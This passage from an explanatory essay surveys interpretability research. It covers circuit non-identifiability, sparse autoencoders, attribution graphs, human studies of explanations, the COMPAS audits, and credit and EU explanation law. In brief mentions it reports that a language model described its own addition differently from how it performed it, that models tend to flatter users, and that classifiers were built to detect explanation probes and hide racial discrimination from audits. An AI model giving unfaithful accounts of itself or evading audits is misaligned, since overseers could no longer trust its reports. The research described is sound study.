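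Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that carries it out. Even XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The researchers counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could in principle implement.

To check whether a formula matches the network, the researchers used interchange interventions. Suppose the formula is "a or b, but not both", and the claim is that a certain unit stores whether both inputs are 1. The network outputs 1 for the inputs 1 and 0. The researchers run it on those inputs again, but replace the unit's activity with its activity for the inputs 1 and 1. If the claim is right, the output should switch to 0. The match is perfect if every such swap has the effect the formula predicts.

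For the XOR network, the researchers tried only two of the possible formulas, so this search was not exhaustive. Both formulas matched perfectly, and the researchers found 159 perfect mappings between a formula and parts of the network, not counting redundant variants. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations. Most were incompatible with one another by the researchers' definition, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

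In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because more than one explanation fits the evidence. More data would not help, since the researchers could already see every weight and had tested every relevant input.

The researchers then varied the size of the network. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers had to leave out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

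The counts exaggerate the problem in some respects. Two circuits that differ only by an idle connection count as two explanations. The unit in the example above also carries enough information for both labels, so "OR" and "AND" are both true of it, much as low income and high debt were both correct reasons for refusing the loan. The lack of a single correct label is still a problem for anyone who reports one as the network's algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve it, because in these experiments simplicity did not single out one candidate.

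XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. A network that does many things with the same units may therefore have fewer competing explanations than the XOR results suggest.

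However, they also found many circuits in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The final part of that network, with layers of only three units, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any working circuit in the first part can be joined to any of these, so if the whole network has any valid circuits, it has at least 3,209. Language models are much larger and do far more, so this result may not apply to them, but nobody has shown why the problem would disappear.

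### Proofs about circuits

Two replies from 2026 try to make explanations of circuits more rigorous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses circuits that match the network on tested inputs but fail on nearly identical ones. It uses verifiers, programs that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region rather than a sample of them.

Their method joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout the region. The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

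They compared this with the usual method, which checks the outputs only on sampled inputs. They ran both on small image classifiers and checked whether the resulting circuits stayed accurate for all images within a small distance of the originals:

| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed accurate | Certified circuits that stayed accurate | Average components (sampled, certified) | Average time (sampled, certified) |
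|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.2 seconds, 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.3 seconds, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.1 seconds, 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes |

The certified circuits needed at most a few more components than the sampled ones, so the sampled ones had failed because they lacked a few important components. Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness in how researchers treat the rest of the network. To test a circuit, researchers have to fix the activity of the components outside it, usually at zero or an average. Circuits found this way stayed accurate in only 33% to 63% of cases when the outside activity could vary over its realistic range.

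A certified circuit is faithful within its region, but it may not be the only one that is. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output always equals its second input. Six units feed into a final XOR. One copies the second input, two copy the first input, two compute the XOR of both inputs, and one is always 0. The unit that copies the second input is a correct circuit by itself. So is each of the four pairs that combine a copy of the first input with an XOR unit, because the first input cancels out. Neither unit in such a pair can be removed. Proving that a circuit has no superfluous units therefore doesn't rule out another correct circuit that shares no units with it.

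Verification time is another limitation. Fifty minutes is acceptable for one circuit in a small image classifier, but current verifiers can't handle leading models. The guarantees also cover only inputs near the chosen examples.

### Recognising the same algorithm twice

The other reply is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without stating what that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026) take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, an analysis of the small model could also apply to the large one.

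Their test makes altered versions of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then compares internal activity. If networks A and B share an algorithm, A should resemble the altered versions of B about as closely as B does. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

To check the score against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into 100 different networks. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms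 are.

They then tried it on language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

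Researchers can't use the test to choose among the thousands of explanations of the XOR network. It could help them avoid applying an explanation of one network to another that it doesn't fit, which is an easy mistake to make with the clock and pizza networks. But someone must first have found which components don't matter, so any error in the circuit also affects the score.

### Sparse autoencoders

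Researchers can't list every circuit in a large language model, and its individual units are often polysemantic. Many therefore start by replacing the units with something easier to label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a combination of features from a large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from that combination. Training minimises:

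reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The penalty pushes most feature strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any one word. The hyperparameter λ sets how strong the penalty is. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do this.

For example, suppose two units in a lender's network are both active at 0.7 for one applicant. In the autoencoder's dictionary, the feature for missed payments corresponds to the first unit alone, the feature for seasonal work to the second alone, and the feature for self-employment to both units equally. The autoencoder could describe the applicant as a seasonal worker who missed a payment, using two features at a strength of 0.7 each, for a total penalty of 1.4λ. Or it could reconstruct the activity equally well with the self-employment feature alone, at a strength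 of about 1 and a penalty of about λ. Training favours the description with the lower penalty, even if the applicant is really a seasonal worker who missed a payment.

This is the same identifiability problem. Mathematicians have shown that a dictionary can be recovered if its features overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They therefore advise researchers to present the features as one workable approximation rather than as the model's true features.

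When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features match, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, as do broad groups of related features, while rare features vary the most. This is a problem for safety work because an auditor may be looking for something that a model rarely does.

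A feature's label can also be unreliable. A feature for words that start with S might not respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. Someone who used the first feature as a detector would miss that word without any sign of the error. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, for example by replacing a feature for "bank" with separate features for investment banks and river banks, so the list of concepts depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

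In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a control similar to the scrambling tests of saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and scored the features with a standard automated method. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words in it. A high interpretability score therefore isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, though features from trained models may still be meaningful.

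In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. The simple probe did better, particularly on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data, and the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Barez and colleagues report more generally that methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering models.

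Probes, however, require someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for, and Barez and colleagues still recommend them for this purpose. The DeepMind comparison did not test that use, so it counts against sparse autoencoders more as detectors than as a way of exploring a model.

### Attribution graphs

Features describe what is active inside a model but not how one feature affects another. Attribution graphs are meant to show these effects for a single prompt. Researchers used them to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 one way but describes doing it another way.

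To build the graph, researchers first train cross-layer transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons instead of reconstructing activity at one point. The perceptrons are the parts of each layer that process each word separately. A replacement model uses the transcoders in their place. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and a line runs from one feature to another if the first contributes to the second. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph could show a path from a feature for Dallas through one for Texas to the answer "Austin".

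The transcoders don't reproduce the original model closely. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers replaced all the perceptrons in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same for only about half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoders missed at each layer, so that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. These error terms appear in the graph as contributions that nobody has explained. The exact match is little evidence that researchers understand the model, because they calculate the error terms from the difference between the replacement and the original.

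The graphs also leave out how attention moves information between words. Researchers record which words the model attended to and hold this fixed. A graph can therefore show what happened to the information from "Dallas" once it had moved to a later word, but not why the model moved it there. The graph may also wrongly predict the effect of suppressing a feature, because the original model might respond by attending to different words.

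Even with these simplifications, the method doesn't always produce a readable graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, so the cases they published are the successes. The method also needs much more computing for deeper models, because the number of parameters in a set of cross-layer transcoders grows with roughly the square of the number of layers. Going from 40 layers to 80 at the same width nearly quadruples it. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. Researchers only have to train a set once for each model, and can then draw as many graphs as they like.

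Methods that search for circuits among the model's own components don't use the replacement model, but they are incomplete too. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Models often have redundant pathways for the same task, and components outside the main circuit may handle unusual cases.

### How much understanding is enough

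Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Some still aim for complete accounts like the one Nanda and colleagues achieved for modular addition. The best argument for this aim is that behavioural tests can only cover situations someone thought to test. A model might behave well in every test but badly in an unfamiliar situation, and a correct account of its mechanism could reveal this in advance. Behavioural tests can also show that a prompt defeats a model's safeguards, but not which part failed or how to repair it.

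Supporters of this ambitious approach can also point to mechanisms that recur across models. Many language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", for example, they raise the probability of "C". If models of different sizes keep learning the same few thousand mechanisms, researchers wouldn't have to start again with each model. Barez and colleagues find reasonable evidence that similar algorithms recur, but weaker evidence that models represent them in the same way.

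Pragmatists would rather choose a task that matters for safety and use whatever method works. They don't mind that a network has thousands of valid explanations, as long as the chosen one predicts what the network will do or lets someone change the network. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and compare it with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists can calculate an orbit without deciding which one is true.

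The pragmatic approach has produced useful tools. Researchers can reduce a model's tendency to agree with the user by adding a steering vector to its activity. They calculate this vector by averaging the difference in activity between examples of honest and flattering replies. But steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from those examples. Supporters of the ambitious approach can reply that researchers need to understand why a tool works to predict when it will fail.

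Sceptics doubt that either approach will deliver what safety requires. The theorems about explanation length and circuit search suggest that a complete account may be too long for anyone to read and too hard to find. Partial accounts often do worse than simpler methods. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, automated investigators tried to predict how a model would behave in different circumstances. Those with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than those who saw only transcripts of its behaviour.

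Sceptics worry most about false confidence. A developer might analyse a few circuits, find nothing wrong and release a model whose dangerous behaviour comes from parts nobody examined. Barez and colleagues support continued research but call this perhaps the most insidious risk of the field. They recommend using mechanistic methods alongside behavioural tests, and say it is not yet clear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

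The evidence favours the pragmatists for now. Experiments on modular addition show that a network can learn an algorithm people understand, but that task has a neat mathematical solution, and nobody has produced a comparable account of a language model in general use. The sceptics are right about most current tools, but poor results from methods that are only a few years old don't show that better ones are impossible. Proving them impossible would take something like the hardness proofs, but for networks that developers train in practice.

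### Language models built to be interpretable

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train models, so some researchers change the training instead of analysing the finished model. An early attempt made the units in each layer compete, so that a strongly active unit suppressed the others. As a result, more units each represented a single concept. But the change also moved some mixtures of concepts into the suppressed units, which researchers were not examining. Those units carried the mixtures at low strength, and a later step that rescales activity amplified them again.

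Gao and colleagues instead restricted the whole network, in work that Barez and colleagues describe. After each training step, Gao's team kept only the largest weights in every part of a transformer and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit during training until fewer than one weight in a hundred remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then received input from only a few others, so researchers could trace the connections by hand. The circuits for particular tasks were much smaller than in ordinary models. Deleting a circuit removed the behaviour, and the circuit alone could produce it.

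A sparse model performs worse than an ordinary model of the same size. Larger sparse models reduce this disadvantage, and can have smaller circuits than a less sparse model that performs equally well. But training them takes far more computation, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even 85 million parameters, the low end of the range that Sun and Toneva studied, is small for a language model.

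The company Guide Labs has tried a less drastic change on a larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers first compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. They then used this program to label more than a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Steerling-8B learned to predict both the text and its labels.

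Just before producing its output, the model has to express its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is therefore also a sum. For example, the word "loan" might have a score of 5, with 3 from a concept for banking, 1 from a concept for household budgets and 1 from the remainder. These figures are exact, because the model computes the score by adding them up. A user who wants less talk of banking can turn down that concept without retraining the model.

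Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models, which were trained with two to 16 times as much computing. Because the models also differ in their data and training, that comparison can't show how much interpretability reduces performance. A better test is their series of smaller models, trained with and without the concepts over a thousandfold range of computing. The concepts made performance slightly worse, and this gap did not grow with scale. As scale increased, the models predicted concepts better and relied less on the remainder.

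Steerling-8B qualifies Moshkovitz and colleagues' statement that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, but doesn't make it obsolete. It shows how much each concept contributed to a word, but not how the model determined that the concept applied, because an ordinary transformer still computes that. The banking concept might respond to the word "interest" in a sentence about hobbies, and an exact sum would accurately show that concept's contribution without explaining the mistake. Part of each score can also come from the remainder, which has no human label.

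All the performance figures come from the company that built the model. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up less than 1% of a model the size of the leading ones. Nobody has trained a model that large with the module, so both the smaller share and the improvement with scale are extrapolations beyond eight billion parameters.

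## Explanations in the hands of users, auditors and courts

Steerling-8B shows users exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. Researchers have studied whether such information helps people make better decisions, but mostly with much simpler models.

### Pricing flats with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people priced New York flats with the help of a model. The model predicted each price as a weighted sum of either two facts about the flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

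People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Most would have done better to follow the two-input model, since on average it was more accurate than they were.

The last flat in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how few bedrooms a flat had, so its price was too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who couldn't. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave the most accurate prices, and people who saw the weights gave the least accurate. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar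 results.

The likely cause is information overload. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In the third, participants priced every flat themselves before they knew about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A lender could do both by flagging unusual applications and asking loan officers for their own view first. But the participants were members of the public, and a loan officer who has used one model for years may notice more.

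These experiments tested an interpretable model rather than post-hoc explanations, so they bear on Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for important decisions. A careful reader can find the bathroom mistake by studying the formula, but seeing the formula didn't make these participants more likely to correct it.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Experience with machine learning doesn't prevent such mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used charts of a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each input. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had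 filled in missing values with the average. This produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant couldn't explain it but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Only one of the 11 noticed that the data contained three names for the same kind of government job. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were interested in, yet they rated their own understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

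Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions or say the model wasn't ready for use. One of them wrote of the scrambled SHAP charts that a college education, full-time work, marriage and white race indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready for use.

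Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's. This is some evidence in favor of using interpretable models, although the two sets of charts also differed in design. The charts may have misled respondents more easily than they would at work, where people can explore the data themselves.

### Clinicians and biased advice

American regulators have asked developers of medical AI to explain their models' logic so that clinicians can catch mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help them do so, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three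 with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs. Anyone who thought about these maps had good reason to distrust the model.

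Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The advice changed this as follows:

| Source of advice | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Heat maps recovered about two points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps might help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

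Other studies of medical images also give little support to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. In another, 118 people who weren't medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and felt that they understood them better.

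Some studies find that explanations help users. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people trust the advice will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that would also make them trust bad advice.

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which doctors may find easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI help. The others received a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often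 than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those given only a diagnosis.

Some of this benefit may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its reasoning and in 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step group still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the explanations had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. This comparison is fairer, though it leaves out cases where AI help made a larger difference.

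Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that explanations help doctors catch a model's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists accepted its diagnosis about 30% of the time if it came with a step-by-step explanation, and between 25% and 31% of the time if it came with little or no explanation. Those who received a list of five possible diagnoses accepted a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time.

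In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone meta-analysed 106 experiments on many tasks besides medical ones. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this.

### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

Auditors often receive no explanation and have to work from a model's outputs. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who faced none, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

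ProPublica also fitted a regression that adjusted for sex, age, criminal history and later offences, and found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

The second finding depends on how the regression treated age. It grouped defendants into those under 25, those 25 to 45, and those over 45, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Suppose the real formula doesn't use race and, for people with the same record, gives a score of 6 at age 26 and 3 at age 44. If two-thirds of the black defendants in the middle band are 26 and the rest are 44, their average score is 5. If one-third of the white defendants in that band are 26 and the rest are 44, their average is 4. The regression would then attribute to race a one-point difference that comes from age.

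Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that ProPublica's assumptions about age had misled it in this way. They plotted the scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with little or no criminal history. These scores followed a curve, although the developer had described the effect of age as linear. The researchers subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left, with and without information about race. Including race improved the predictions little, so they concluded that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

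They had to make assumptions too. The age curve was their hypothesis about a formula they couldn't see, and they lacked many of the defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. Their argument doesn't change ProPublica's first finding, which came from counting errors rather than from a regression. They respond to that finding separately, by showing that a model based only on age would have similarly unequal error rates.

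Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and later became Equivant, defended the score in 2016 by a different standard, saying that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. This is compatible with ProPublica's error rates, because when two groups reoffend at different overall rates, an imperfect score generally can't have equal error rates for both groups and also indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each.

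Equivant said in 2018 that the COMPAS risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items in the questionnaire measure a defendant's needs. But it has kept the score's weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the judges received written warnings, including one about this secrecy. With the formula, anyone could quickly work out how age affects the score. Because neither team had it, both had to make assumptions about age, and their conclusions about race depended on those assumptions.

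### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. These must be the reasons the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance stating that lenders can't avoid this duty by using a model too complex to explain. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

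The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also lets lenders select the reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the minimum. In the loan example, these two baselines gave different main reasons. A letter about that model could mention all three inputs. For a model with 50 inputs, however, the two comparisons could produce different lists of four reasons, and both lists would comply.

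Correlated inputs add another difficulty, because popular attribution methods assume that inputs are independent. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, examines this assumption using artificial data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, which Cickovic and Serafino consider realistic for credit data.

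One study fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the inputs by importance with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. It compared each ranking with the true one on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), and repeated the whole process 500 times. With independent inputs, agreement was close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. For comparison, a ranking of ten inputs that puts the most important one last but keeps the other nine in order scores 0.45.

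The true ranking in this experiment came from the weights that generated the data, not from the weights the models learned. A model may rely on a correlated substitute, as in Ragodos and colleagues' simulation, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would then get a low score. Regulation B requires lenders to report what a model relied on. The results are weaker evidence against using attributions for that purpose than against using them to find out what causes people to repay.

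Cickovic and Serafino, who write in their own names rather than the Bank's, suggest grouping correlated inputs and explaining each group as a whole. A lender could, for example, report one score for several measures of job stability. Most developers don't do the work this takes, and the groups can be hard to choose when many inputs are correlated. Observational SHAP allows for correlation but is hard to compute with many inputs. A causal version needs a reliable diagram of how the inputs cause one another, and developers rarely have one.

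### The right to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Its preamble also mentions a right to an explanation, but the preamble isn't binding, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) said that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

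The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question of what explanation people are owed for automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough, because the customer couldn't be expected to understand either. Saying how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

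A full list of a network's weights would therefore fail this legal test, even though it is a complete explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense. Something close to a counterfactual explanation could pass, but the Court didn't say which counterfactual a company should choose when there are many. It did require a company that claims its method is a trade secret to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

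Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most credit scoring counts as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who relies on a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

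Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the Act's high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so applicants may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

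### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can do what these laws intend. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a lender explaining why it refused a loan. The developer wants an accurate explanation, but the lender would rather give one that the applicant can't use against it.

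The lender can get such an explanation without lying. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the baseline data, and even the model, since several models may be equally accurate. On a standard German credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated using one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

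A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use to probe a model. The models discriminated by race when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

According to Bordt and colleagues, having an auditor check a lender's explanations doesn't make them useful. The auditor can't tell whether an explanation matches the lender's model without running the model, and an auditor who can run it doesn't need the explanation, because they can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on data of their own choosing.

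Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell were more hopeful in 2017, arguing that counterfactual explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the company revealing its model. An explanation can do some of this even if the lender picked it from a hundred others. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that debt payments of $400 a month would have been low enough. If the applicant pays only $300, they know the lender's data are wrong and can demand a correction. The lender has also made a specific claim, which a court could check by running the model once. Applicants could plan with more confidence if the lender also told them when the advice stops holding, as on an explanation card.

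Explanations are less useful for proving or disproving discrimination. El-Sharif (2022) points out in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* that EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Detecting this requires comparing outcomes between groups, which an explanation of one refusal doesn't do. When Apple launched a credit card in 2019, for example, women appeared to get lower limits than men with similar finances. Gender wasn't an input to the model, so an attribution couldn't have given it a score. New York's financial regulator examined the lending data and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

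Comparing outcomes can miss unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Approval rates would look equal, but the first applicant would be closer to refusal if their debts grew. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model is free of this bias, partly because lenders can manipulate them. To detect it, an auditor would have to vary the debts of applicants from both groups and compare how their scores change.

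Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for auditors with access to the model, but weaker for applicants, who usually have no access but can still use an explanation to find an error in their data. If a society doesn't want to give lenders this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to ban black-box models from such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

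## What a finished model reveals about its settings

A lender can choose its model's settings as freely as it chooses an explanation method, and applicants and auditors rarely see a record of either choice. These outsiders may have only the model's weights, or only its outputs. Researchers have tested how much can be learned about the settings from each, usually by training thousands of networks with known settings and training another program to predict those settings.

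### Values recovered from weights

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings. They then trained other networks to predict six of these settings from a classifier's weights. The six were the training data, the batch size (how many examples each update uses), the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the function each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, the method of choosing starting weights, and augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The predictions were fairly accurate for every setting except batch size.

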